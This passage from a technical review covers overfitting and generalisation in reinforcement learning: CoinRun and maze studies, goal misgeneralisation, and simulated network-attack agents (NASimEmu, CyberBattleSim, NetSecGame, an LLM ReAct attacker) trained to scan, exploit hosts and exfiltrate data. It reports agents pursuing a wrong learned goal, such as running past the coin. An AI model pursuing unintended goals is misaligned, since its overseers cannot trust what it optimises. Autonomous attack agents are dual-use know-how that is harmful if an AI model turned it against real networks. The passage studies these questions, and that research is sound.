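The type of neural network also affected overfitting. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, which suits mazes where an object has the same value wherever it lies. Fully connected networks must learn that value separately for each position. With 100 training mazes, both types scored 2.1 in training, but on new mazes the convolutional agents scored 1.2 and the fully connected ones 0.9. Larger convolutional networks scored 1.4 on new mazes, even though they were better at memorising random rewards. A large capacity for memorising evidently does less harm if the network's structure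 suits the task.

### CoinRun and the number of training levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a video game called CoinRun to test how many training levels an agent needs to play well on new ones. The character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A generator produces each level from a number, so researchers can make as many as they like. The researchers trained each agent with PPO for 256 million steps on its own fixed set of levels, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. They compared a small convolutional network with a deeper one.

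| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved (%) | Small network: new levels solved (%) | Deeper network: training levels solved (%) | Deeper network: new levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

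For the small network, the generalisation gap shrank from 32.7 points with 100 training levels to 1.7 with 16,000. A third of that reduction came from doing worse on the training levels. The deeper network had no advantage when trained on 100 levels, but with 4,000 it scored 17.5 points higher on new levels. A better architecture seems to help only when the training levels are varied enough for the network to learn what they have in common.

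The number of training levels needed to avoid overfitting depends heavily on the game. In randomly generated mazes where it could see only the nearest squares, an agent with memory solved 92% of its 1,000 training mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, adding training levels eventually raised even the training score, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach the skills needed for hard ones.

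They also tried to reduce overfitting on a fixed set of 500 levels. Four methods raised the score on new levels: penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, covering parts of the picture with coloured rectangles, and normalising each batch of data. Making the agent take random actions, or rewarding it for a less predictable policy, helped more than any of these, but those agents trained for twice as long as most of the others.

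This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. Both teams found that randomness during training can improve performance on new levels, by an amount that depends on the game. The stronger finding from the mazes is that adding randomness to the training levels does not show whether an agent has overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues used separate test levels to check for that.

### Running past the coin

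The coin is at the far right of every CoinRun level, including the test levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The win rate alone can hide this, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have collected it in 55.5%, so the apparent partial success was almost entirely luck. The tested agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, so a large number of levels does not help if the same misleading regularity holds in all of them.

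Langosco and colleagues tested which goal the agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The part of PPO that estimates the value of a position instead gave the highest value to standing in front of the wall, and neither it nor the part that chooses actions had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

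Other tasks produced similar failures. An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of 102 cases). Another agent earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and when the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level could collect coins placed anywhere. A maze required more variation. When the goal appeared at random within one corner region, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

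Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their formal test takes the path $\tau$ that the agent followed in the new environment and asks whether

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

One test compares the average probability of an agent's path under hypothetical agents that each pursue some goal with its average probability under policies that need not pursue any. If the first probability is larger and the reward is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a probability of 0.07.

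An attack agent that always targets the first reachable host shows a failure of capability, because on a new network it usually repeats an attack that achieves nothing. An agent with goal misgeneralisation would scan the new network, choose exploits that work and move between subnets, but it would then take over the host at the address that held the valuable data during training and ignore the host that holds it now.

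The distinction is less clear if the first host in the list is vulnerable but useless. The agent then takes over one useless host after another, and whether this counts as pursuing a goal depends on which goals are considered. Langosco and colleagues concede that choosing this set of goals is hard in complex environments.

They also argue that agents misgeneralise goals only when their training is varied enough to produce robust skills, since agents trained without that variety tend to memorise simple action sequences. An agent trained on a single network is thus more likely to lose its competence on a new one. An agent trained on thousands of networks that all keep their sensitive hosts in the last subnet is more likely to learn the wrong goal.

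### Remedies and recent results

Kirk and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups by what they change. The first makes training more like testing, by altering the observations, as with the coloured rectangles in CoinRun, or by domain randomisation, which draws a new random environment for each training episode. The second builds in properties that remain useful when the test environments differ from the training ones, such as a convolutional network's equal treatment of all positions. The third addresses problems specific to reinforcement learning or improves the learning process.

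Making training resemble testing works best when researchers know how the test environments will differ. Otherwise, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, they train on as many tasks as possible and hope that one is close enough to the test task.

How well an agent generalizes also depends on how the test environment differs from the training environments. According to Kirk and colleagues, the easiest case is probably a value between those seen in training, such as a network of 12 hosts after training on networks of 10 and 15. New combinations of familiar elements are harder, such as a known service on an operating system that never ran it in training. Values outside the training range, such as 50 hosts, are harder still, and an entirely new kind of service is the hardest. They see no reason to expect standard methods to handle the last two cases without built-in knowledge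 or some way of adapting during the episode.

They also criticise benchmarks that generate each level entirely from a random number. Such a benchmark can show that an agent fails on new levels, but not which difference caused the failure, because the number doesn't correspond to any one feature of the level. They recommend combining random generation with features that the researcher can set directly.

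Researchers still use the standard test, which trains an agent on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a collection of generated games that includes CoinRun, and tests it on all the levels the generator can produce. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports gains over PPO for a new form of value learning, but three games, Chaser, Heist and Maze, "remain challenging". In Heist and Maze the agent has to find its way through an unfamiliar layout, which makes them the closest of these games to an attack on a network. Researchers now also run the test on agents that learn from recordings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a model of each game on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, using games selected partly because earlier methods of this type had done poorly on them.

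*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained language models to program. A model trained on 20,000 artificial problems, divided equally among four types of task, did better than one trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and it also generalised better to other kinds of problem. As in the moved-coin experiment, what the examples have in common can matter more than how many there are. However, language models start with a great deal of knowledge, so the numbers may not apply to agents that learn from scratch.

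*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the same problem by changing the training objective. A policy's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy gets. The paper argues that preventing goal misgeneralisation under every possible change requires keeping the largest regret as small as possible. Agents trained to maximise their worst return can still learn the wrong goal.

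*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) tries to predict from an agent's weights how well it will generalise. To get a wide range of scores, the study trained each agent on a single small grid and tested it on 1,000 others. With several training grids per agent, the scores would have clustered around the average, without the complete failures that the predictor also had to learn from. Agents trained on one environment can therefore differ greatly on new ones, so testing only one such agent gives weak evidence, because it may be a lucky or unlucky case.

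*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, for some families of environments, no agent can act optimally in every one without first learning there. For the same reason, even a flawless general attack policy performs below the optimum when it has to spend actions on scanning.

### Where networks differ from games

An action such as "move right" means the same thing on every level of CoinRun and in every random maze. In CoinRun, the agent sees each level as a 64 by 64 pixel image and controls the character with the same few buttons. The mazes were 3 to 25 squares wide, but the agent always saw a nine by nine patch and could only step to a neighbouring square.

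An attack agent's observations and actions depend on the network it attacks. With eight possible actions per host, a network of 16 hosts has 128 actions and one of 17 hosts has 136. A policy with 128 outputs has no outputs for the 17th host. Even if the number of hosts stays the same, "exploit host 7" refers to a different machine in each network, so what the agent learned about that action on one network may be useless on the next.

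Hosts also have no natural order, so neighbouring entries in a list of hosts may be unrelated. In an image, neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene, which convolutional networks exploit. A network of 16 hosts has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orderings. A policy that reads hosts by position has to learn that these orderings are equivalent, whereas an invariant policy treats them as equivalent by design.

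For these reasons, we can't convert the numbers of levels into numbers of computer networks. Even within the experiments, the number of levels varied from a few thousand to more than 100,000 across games and neural networks. Computer networks that differ only in the order of their hosts would add to the count without adding a new attack problem, although they would teach the agent to ignore that order.

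Some remedies also depend on small changes having small effects. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses data from a single environment to estimate what would happen in slightly different ones, assuming that rewards and the effects of actions change linearly near the original setting. This suits a quantity such as the weight of a robot's arm, but it is less suited to firewalls, because a firewall either lets a service through or blocks it, and changing one rule can cut off the only route to the goal.

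Networks are easier to study than games in another respect. *Before We Adapt* (2026) examines agents that learn a model of their environment. It changes the physical conditions and the format of the observations separately to find out which limits transfer. On a network, renaming or reordering the hosts changes only the format, whereas a new CoinRun level may simply be harder than the old ones.

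## Agents that read hosts by position: NASimEmu and CyberBattleSim

Researchers usually fit a varying, unordered set of hosts into a fixed-size neural network by giving each host a numbered slot in the input and a matching slot in the output. Some working with NASim and CyberBattleSim have tried designs that treat all hosts alike, which lets them investigate how much of the overfitting comes from the slots.

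### Why a lesson about slot 3 does not carry over to slot 7

Janisch and colleagues included a typical slot-based model in their experiments with NASimEmu, an extended version of NASim. A vector $x_i$ describes each host the agent has discovered, including its operating system, its known services and whether the attacker controls it. The model places these vectors end to end, in the order in which the agent discovered the hosts. It has room for 30 hosts and fills the empty slots with zeros. It then computes

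$$h = f\Bigl(b + \sum_{i=1}^{30} W_i x_i\Bigr), \qquad z_{j,a} = u_{j,a}\cdot h + c_{j,a}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden layer, $f$ is a simple non-linear function and $z_{j,a}$ is the score for taking action $a$ against the host in slot $j$. The model excludes actions against empty slots, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Each slot has its own input weights $W_i$ and output weights $u_{j,a}$.

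Suppose the host in slot 3 runs a vulnerable service, and the agent's exploit $e$ against it succeeds. PPO responds by making that action more likely. The scores affect the log-probability of the chosen action as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(3,e)}{\partial z_{j,a}} = \mathbb{1}\bigl[(j,a)=(3,e)\bigr] - \pi(j,a)$$

This is positive only for the chosen action. The update therefore raises the score for the exploit against slot 3 and lowers the score for the same exploit against slot 7, because the probabilities must add up to 1. On the input side, the update changes the weights in $W_3$ that respond to the vulnerable service. The corresponding weights in $W_7$ change only if the host in slot 7 also runs that service, because otherwise their input is zero.

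If a vulnerable host later appears in slot 7, the agent will not have learned to connect the service in that slot with the exploit against that slot. It has to find the connection again by trial and error, as it does for every other slot.

When a slot stays empty throughout training, its inputs are always zero, so its input weights keep their random starting values. When a larger network fills that slot, the random weights add noise to the hidden layer, which affects the scores for every host.

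In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024) point out that filling slots with zeros and ruling out invalid actions only make the sizes match. Slot 7 still holds whichever host the agent found seventh, and that host can change even between episodes on the same network. The designer must also choose a maximum number of hosts. A high limit leaves much of the model unused, and a low one excludes larger networks.

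### One set of weights for all hosts

The alternative that Janisch and colleagues tested processes each host separately with the same weights, then combines the results:

$$e_i = f(W x_i + b), \qquad g = \Bigl[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \,;\ \max_i e_i\Bigr], \qquad z_{i,a} = u_a\cdot[e_i\,;\,g] + c_a$$

The embedding $e_i$ is a vector that represents host $i$ inside the model. Pooling combines the embeddings of all $n$ hosts into a summary $g$, which contains the average and maximum of each component across the hosts. The score for an action against host $i$ depends on $e_i$ and $g$.

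If a host moves from slot 3 to slot 7, its embedding moves with it. The average and the maximum do not depend on the order, so $g$ and the score for attacking that host stay the same. A successful exploit changes $W$ and $u_e$, which the model uses for every host, so what it learns applies wherever a similar host appears. The formulas also work for any $n$.

The slot-based model has 77,294 parameters and the invariant one has 4,684. Both totals match exactly if we assume 30 features and ten actions per host, 64 hidden units, eight extra inputs for the order of discovery in the invariant model, and one output in each model for ending the episode. Under that assumption, each slot has 2,570 parameters of its own, and only 194 of the slot-based model's parameters aren't specific to a slot.

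Pooling also discards information. The average shows roughly how common a feature is among the discovered hosts, and the maximum shows whether any host has it, but neither shows how the subnets are connected. The model may therefore be unable to distinguish two networks that have the same hosts but different connections.

The model is also not fully invariant, because Janisch and colleagues add to each host's features an encoding of when the agent discovered it. This encoding is meant to indicate where the attack began and which hosts were discovered most recently. The slot-based model gets the same information from the order of its slots. An agent with the invariant model could therefore still learn to attack the second host it discovers.

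### The NASimEmu experiment

NASimEmu can generate many networks from one scenario, which fixes the subnets and their connections but leaves the number of hosts and their configurations partly random. Janisch and colleagues trained both models on two scenarios and tested them on two others.

| Scenario | Where the attack starts | Other subnets | Where sensitive hosts can be | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
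| One subnet | Exposed subnet with a single host | User | Nowhere | Training |
| Two subnets | Exposed subnet with a single host | User, service | Service | Training |
| Three subnets | Exposed subnet with a single host | User, service, and a database subnet behind the user subnet | Service, database | Test |
| Three subnets, user entry | User subnet | As above, with the exposed subnet | Service, database | Test |

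Each scenario had a small version, with subnets of 1, 1–3 or 2–5 hosts, and a medium version, with subnets of 1, 4–6 or 6–10 hosts. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents on small networks and tested them on medium ones, and in another they did the reverse. They trained each model six times with PPO in each experiment, using 256 simulated networks in parallel.

In both experiments, the two models earned similar rewards on the training scenarios, and the invariant model earned more on the new ones. The researchers plotted the average reward per step but warn that the vertical axes are not comparable between the two experiments, or between training and new scenarios. For instance, about half of the training episodes took place in a network with no sensitive hosts to find. The plots therefore show which model did better on the new scenarios, but subtracting one plot from another does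 not give a generalisation gap.

Memorised addresses cannot explain the difference between the models. NASimEmu shuffles host and subnet identifiers at the start of every episode, so a policy that looked up addresses would have failed in training too.

Untrained slots probably explain part of the difference when agents moved from small to medium networks. The small training networks filled only about a third of the 30 slots, so hosts in the medium networks occupied slots whose weights training had never updated. For this reason, Janisch and colleagues also trained agents on medium networks and tested them on small ones. Medium networks have enough hosts to train every slot that a small network can fill, but the slot-based model still did worse.

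A likely explanation for the rest is that each slot's weights specialize in the kind of host that fills it during training. In both training scenarios, the agent always discovers the single host in the exposed subnet first, so the weights for slot 1 only process that host. When the attack starts in the user subnet, slot 1 holds a user machine instead. The invariant model also has access to the order of discovery, but it learns about services from every host it sees.

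However, the experiment does not isolate this cause. The number of hosts, the wiring, the starting point and the location of the sensitive hosts all changed, and the models differed in size by a factor of more than 16. Testing a small slot-based model would have shown whether fewer parameters help on their own. In the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger convolutional networks did better on new mazes, so smaller models do not always overfit less.

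Episodes also lasted only 20 steps. An agent that scans each host before attacking it needs about nine successful actions to get from the exposed subnet to data in the database subnet, which leaves little room for mistakes. A policy that transfers but works slowly could score almost as badly as one that does not transfer.

Neither model has memory, although the simulator partly compensates by including everything the agent has discovered so far in the observation. A scan that finds nothing new leaves the observation unchanged, so the agent chooses from the same probabilities as before and often repeats the scan. It also cannot use the empty result to work out which scenario it is in. Janisch and colleagues argue that to do well on new networks, an agent needs invariance to the number and order of hosts, information about how subnets connect, and memory. Their invariant model has only the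 first, so its advantage over the slot-based model is weak evidence of how well a model with all three would do.

### Looking at two hosts at a time

Terranova and colleagues removed the slots from CyberBattleSim by restricting what the agent sees. At each step, the agent observes one source host it controls, one target host it has discovered, and six summary figures, such as the number of hosts it has found. Of its eleven actions, four gather information or credentials, three try different types of connection to the target, and four move the source or target forwards or backwards through a list of hosts.

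These numbers stay the same on every network. If the agent instead chose the source, the target and the action all at once, a network of 100 hosts would require about 40,000 outputs. But moving through the lists takes time. With 80 hosts in a circular list, reaching a randomly chosen one takes 20 moves on average. The order of the list affects how long an attack takes, but no weight in the neural network belongs to a particular position.

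The researchers generated 500 networks of 50 to 100 hosts and sorted them into five groups by connectivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how few steps it takes to get from any host to the others:

$$C = 1 - \frac{L}{2(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of hosts and $L$ the average length of the shortest path between two hosts. If no path exists, its length counts as $2(N-1)$. They calculated $C$ once for links that give the attacker access and once for links that merely reveal another host, then combined the two with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They left out the least connected group because its networks had hardly any weaknesses to exploit.

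In each of the other four groups, an agent trained on 60 networks. The researchers used 20 more to select the best version of the agent and kept the last 20 for the final test. They compared six learning algorithms, training each one 20 times per group. PPO did best. A version with memory did worse, perhaps because the observation already records which weaknesses the agent has tried.

The table shows the percentage of reachable hosts that the PPO agents captured on held-out networks within 500 steps.

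| Connectivity in training | Tested on 0.2–0.4 | Tested on 0.4–0.6 | Tested on 0.6–0.8 | Tested on 0.8–1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 64.5 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 60.8 | 64.1 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 66.5 |

Scores in the same column are comparable because they come from the same group of networks. Training on a different group never lowered the score by more than 6.6 percentage points, so these agents coped fairly well with changes in connectivity. But even the agents trained on the matching group failed to capture at least a third of the reachable hosts.

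Some of that shortfall occurs because the agents are slow. For agents trained and tested on the 0.4–0.6 group, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 steps increased the share of hosts captured from 58.8% to 68.7%. The share of attack paths found rose from 61.3% to 79.9%, which is the study's headline figure of 80%. The study counts an attack path as a single link, in which a weakness on one host reveals valid credentials for another, rather than a complete route through the network. The agents could have captured the same hosts with as few as 28% of the actions they took under the 500-step limit, and 18% of those they took under the 1,500-step limit.

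Terranova and colleagues report no scores on the training networks, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall is overfitting. If the agents also captured 70% of hosts on those networks, there would be no gap between training and test scores, and the shortfall would come from exploration or the limited view. The study shows that one policy can work on many unseen networks from the same generator. However, all six algorithms used the two-host view, so there is no slot-based baseline for measuring how much that view contributed.

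The model had no slots for hosts, but it still had an output for each kind of weakness. An agent that met a new kind had no action for it, so the researchers would have had to add an output and retrain the agent.

### Describing weaknesses as well as hosts

The same team addressed this limitation in *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025) and in a new version of the simulator, C-CyberBattleSim. The agent now outputs a description of an action instead of picking one from a list, and the simulator finds the closest available action.

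C-CyberBattleSim's *DRL Agent Spaces* gives the details. A graph autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to compress a graph into a short list of numbers, turns the visible part of the network into a vector of fixed length $p$. Reordering the hosts does not change this vector. The autoencoder also produces a vector of length $p$ for each host. A language model converts the written description of each weakness into a vector of length $q$, and a final set of $|O|$ numbers indicates which type of outcome the attacker wants. The policy is then a function

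$$\pi: \mathbb{R}^{p} \rightarrow \mathbb{R}^{2p+q+|O|}$$

whose output describes a source host, a target host, a weakness and an outcome. None of these lengths depends on the number of hosts or weaknesses. An agent that has learned to use one weakness can therefore select another with a similar description, even if the second one never appeared in training. In a conventional design with 100 hosts and 829 weaknesses, there would be more than eight million combinations of source, target and weakness before counting outcomes.

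If the autoencoder gives two hosts nearly identical vectors, a small error in the output can select the wrong one. This does no harm when the hosts are interchangeable, but it matters if only one of them leads to the next subnet.

The *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2025) of LORIA, the computer science laboratory in Nancy where the team works, summarises the results. The researchers tested agents in 800 scenarios containing various selections of 829 real weaknesses. Agents with the continuous descriptions scaled 9.3 times better on average than agents that chose from a discrete list. When they trained in simpler scenarios and moved to more complex ones, their average generalisation score was 89%. On scans of real and emulated networks, they scored 75% as high as agents trained directly on those scans.

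Of these figures, only the 9.3-fold improvement compares the new design with an older one, and it concerns scalability. LORIA does not define the generalisation score or give one for a slot-based agent, so it is unclear how much of the 89% comes from the continuous descriptions and how much from training on varied scenarios. The simulator would allow a comparison of these designs. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Training the DRL Agent*, users can train agents with the original list of all hosts, the two-host view or the continuous descriptions.

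The 75% figure is easier to interpret because it has a clear reference point. However, overfitting does not account for all of the missing 25%, since even a flawless general policy would perform somewhat worse than a specialist.

### What an invariant policy can still overfit to

A policy that ignores host names and list positions can still rely on anything else that stays the same across its training networks, and reordering the hosts does not reveal such shortcuts.

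In both of NASimEmu's training scenarios, for example, the user subnet contains no sensitive hosts and has no other subnet behind it, so an agent does best to avoid it. In the three-subnet test scenario, the database subnet lies behind the user subnet. An agent that starts in the exposed subnet has to break into a user machine and scan from there before it can see the database subnet. A policy that has learned to avoid user machines will miss the database subnet, however well it scans and exploits hosts elsewhere.

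One run suggests that an agent may have learned this rule. Janisch and colleagues trained the invariant model on the two small training scenarios and let it attack a network of virtual machines built from one of them. The agent broke into a host in one subnet, found no sensitive data, and moved to the other subnet, where it reached a sensitive host within 17 steps. The researchers suggest that the agent recognised the first subnet as the user subnet, but it could also have picked the next host by chance. Because the network came from a training scenario, the run shows transfer from simulation to real software but not to a new topology.

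The agent could also use a database service to identify hosts worth attacking. In all four NASimEmu scenarios, every sensitive host runs this service, as do some other hosts chosen at random. Relying on it works equally well in training and testing, so the experiment does not test whether an agent would find sensitive data stored in some other way. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level, so researchers had to move it to test whether agents were seeking the coin or just heading for the end.

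CyberBattleSim's generator creates a similar risk. Terranova and colleagues included a type of connection that never gives access to anything, to see whether agents would learn to ignore it. It was equally useless on the test networks. An agent that had learned to always ignore this connection would still ignore it on a network where it was the only way in. The six summary figures may be another weak point. An agent trained on networks of 50 to 100 hosts has never encountered the counts of a 500-host network, and all the held-out networks were in the same size range as the training networks.

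An agent that receives continuous descriptions can overfit to the wording of a weakness's description. *Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026) describes how the simulator infers the effects of a weakness from its metadata, and C-CyberBattleSim's *Welcome to the Documentation!* adds that a classifier does this using the written description. The agent receives a vector computed from the same description, so words and effects may match more closely in the simulator than in reality. If the classifier consistently mislabels one kind of weakness, the agent can earn reward by learning that mistake. Testing on new simulated networks would not expose this as long as the same classifier determines what each attack achieves.

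## Changing only the addresses: the NetSecGame experiment

The NASimEmu experiment changed several features of the network at once. In March 2026, Ondřej and colleagues published a NetSecGame experiment that changed only the addresses. They gave one company network six sets of addresses, trained agents on five of them and tested the agents on the sixth. A human tester would have the same job on all six networks.

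Some agents failed almost completely when only the addresses changed. The researchers concluded that renaming hosts can break policies that implicitly memorise identifiers. But one of the agents that failed in their experiment never received an address as input, which complicates this conclusion.

### The task and its scoring

The company has a client network and a server network with five hosts each. Hosts in the same network can reach one another. The firewall lets clients connect to three of the five servers and blocks all connections from servers to clients, but both networks can reach the internet. The attacker starts on a randomly chosen client. It has to find the server that holds the data, take control of it and copy the data to a machine outside the company. In the example task from the Stratosphere Laboratory, the attacker controls that outside machine from the start.

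Agents have five types of action: scan a network for hosts, find the services on a host, exploit a service, search a host for data and exfiltrate data. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame Architecture*, part of the simulator's documentation, lists what each one requires. The agent must control the host it acts from, and it must have discovered a service before exploiting it. It can search only hosts it controls. It can exfiltrate only data it has found, and only between two hosts it controls.

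Reaching the goal adds 100 to the return, each step subtracts 1, and failing subtracts another 10. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a win in $n$ steps returns $100 - n$ and an episode that runs out of steps returns −110. The highest possible return is 95, for a win in five steps that uses each type of action once.

An agent that picks at random from the currently valid actions won 6.0% of episodes on the sixth network. The other results on that network were as follows.

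| Agent | Training | Practice on the sixth network | Win rate (%) | Average steps in a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None | 6.0 | Not reported |
| DQN, one buffer | 5,000 episodes | None | 2.07 | 10.3 |
| DQN, two buffers | 5,000 episodes | None | 2.47 or 3.07 | 15.3 |
| DDQN with text embeddings | Until it converged | None | 0 | No wins |
| Reptile | 100,000 episodes | Yes | 2.76 | 58.4 |
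| MAML | 100,000 episodes | 150 episodes | 40.0 | 62.0 |
| Concept-based Q-learning | 331,000 episodes | None | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| LLM-BERT | 13,109 recorded actions | None | 51.6 | 29.2 |
| ReAct (prompted language model) | None | None | 95.1 | 27.8 |

The study gives two figures for the DQN with two buffers, 2.47% where it reports the DQN experiments and 3.07% where it compares all the agents. Either way, this DQN scored lower than the random agent.

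### Two agents that learn action values

At each step, the DQN lists the valid actions and describes each one with twelve numbers, instead of having fixed outputs for particular hosts. Three numbers describe the host it would act from, such as how many services that host runs. Six describe the target, including how far the attack on it has progressed, whether the agent controls it, how many of its services are known and whether a firewall blocks the way. The last three summarise the whole known network, for example the share of known hosts that the agent controls. A small neural network turns each action's twelve numbers into five values, one for each type of action, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest of all these values.

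One version of the DQN learned from a single buffer of past experiences. The other kept a second buffer for steps that had made progress or reached the goal, and drew part of each training batch from it. This gives more weight to successes, which failures would far outnumber in a single buffer.

The DDQN (double deep Q-network) is a variant of DQN that uses a second, slowly updated copy of its neural network to keep value estimates from drifting upwards. NetSecGame provides the information available to the agent as structured text full of addresses. A pretrained language encoder converted this text into an embedding, which was the DDQN's input. The neural network then produced a value for every action in the game, and the agent took the valid action with the highest value.

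To have one output per action, the DDQN needed the complete list of actions at the start of the game, which none of the other agents received. The outputs also have the same problem as the slots in the earlier NASim designs, because the same output may refer to different hosts under different sets of addresses. However, the study is unclear about whether the DDQN had one output per action, because elsewhere it describes the DDQN as scoring embeddings of a state and an action together.

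The researchers also changed the DDQN's reward, because the simulator rewards only the final success. They added 50 when an action changed the state, subtracted 50 when it did not, and divided the total by ten. A step that reveals a new host therefore earns 4.9, and a step that changes nothing earns −5.1.

### Agents that practise on the test network

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for a set of starting parameters from which an agent can learn a new task quickly. Here each task is the company network under one set of addresses. Training has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the agent starts from the shared parameters $\theta$, plays some episodes on network $i$ and adjusts the parameters to suit it. In the outer loop, it plays further episodes with the adjusted parameters $\theta'_i$ and changes $\theta$ so that the next adjustment will work better. With a single inner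 step, this amounts to

$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta'_i)$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the agent did, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the steps. The second gradient passes through the first update, which makes it expensive to compute. Reptile avoids this by moving the shared parameters part of the way towards the adjusted ones:

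$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon\,(\theta'_i - \theta)$$

In each of 500 rounds, MAML trained on five tasks, using 30 episodes for three inner steps and ten for the outer step. On the sixth network, it played 150 practice episodes, updating its parameters three times, and then 350 scored episodes. The 40% is therefore not zero-shot transfer. Practice may be acceptable when the attacker can return to the same network many times, but 150 episodes of up to 100 steps can require up to 15,000 actions. GAP, a method that trains on many generated networks, also uses meta-learning.

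The study does not report MAML's score on the sixth network before practice, so it is unknown how much of the 40% came from practice. Practice alone was not enough, because Reptile used the same inputs, neural network and practice procedure and still did worse than random. Reptile's win rate had fluctuated throughout training without lasting improvement, so it probably began practice from a poor starting point.

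Both agents received the same twelve numbers per action as the DQN, but other differences make the DQN an imperfect control for the effect of meta-learning. For each candidate action, MAML used only the score for that action's type, then drew an action at random according to the resulting probabilities, whereas the DQN always took the action with the highest value. MAML's tasks also placed the goal at random in every episode. Giving a trained DQN 150 practice episodes, or making it choose at random in the same way as MAML, would have been a cleaner comparison.

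### Replacing addresses with concepts

The concept-based agent uses tabular Q-learning, but a translation layer between the simulator and the Q-table applies fixed rules to replace every address in the state with a description. An internal host becomes "host" if the agent controls it and "unknown" if it does not. Once a scan has revealed a host's services, the layer adds labels for those services to the host's name. A network's name records how many of its hosts the agent has found. Known data and firewall blocks stay attached to the renamed hosts.

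Suppose the agent has found a web server at some address. The table holds a value for exploiting the web service on "a host with a web service", so that entry still applies if the server moves to another address. The lookup table in the invented three-stage network lacked this advantage.

To turn an action chosen from the table into a real one, the translation layer finds a controlled host that fits the source's description and a known host that fits the target's, then fills in their addresses. It leaves the name of the service or data unchanged. If several hosts fit, it generally picks one at random.

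Before any service scan, two uncontrolled servers look the same to the agent, so it can decide to scan "an unknown host" but not which one. The agent also has a filter that removes any action whose source, target and type, all expressed as concepts, match those of an action it has already tried. If the random pick lands on the wrong one of two matching hosts, the filter may stop the agent from trying the right one. This could explain some of the lost episodes, but the study does not test how often it happens.

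Other filters use knowledge about attacks to stop the agent from scanning for services it already knows, exploiting hosts it already controls or trying to cross a firewall that has already blocked it. The agent also trained with its own reward function, which gave 1,000 for success, −1,000 for detection or failure, −100 for running out of time and −100 for any step that changed nothing.

That reward causes a problem in the comparison with other agents. The study lists the agent's average return on the sixth network as 62.0, just behind ReAct's 63.9, and treats the positive figure as a sign of a good policy. In the agent's own results the return is 620.83. This is exactly what a 65.53% win rate gives if each win counts 1,000 and each loss −100:

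$$0.6553 \times 1000 - 0.3447 \times 100 = 620.83$$

The 62.0 therefore seems to be the agent's private reward divided by ten. Under the simulator's own rewards, wins after 49.9 steps and losses of −110 would give about −5, close to the −6.5 that LLM-BERT earned. This does not affect the win rate.

### Agents built on a language model

ReAct is a way of prompting a language model to reason about a situation before acting. Ondřej and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, without training it on the task. They used one prompt to give the model the rules and current state as text and have it analyse what it could do, and a second to get the next action. The model also receives its last ten actions and their results, so it has a short memory within an episode but none between episodes.

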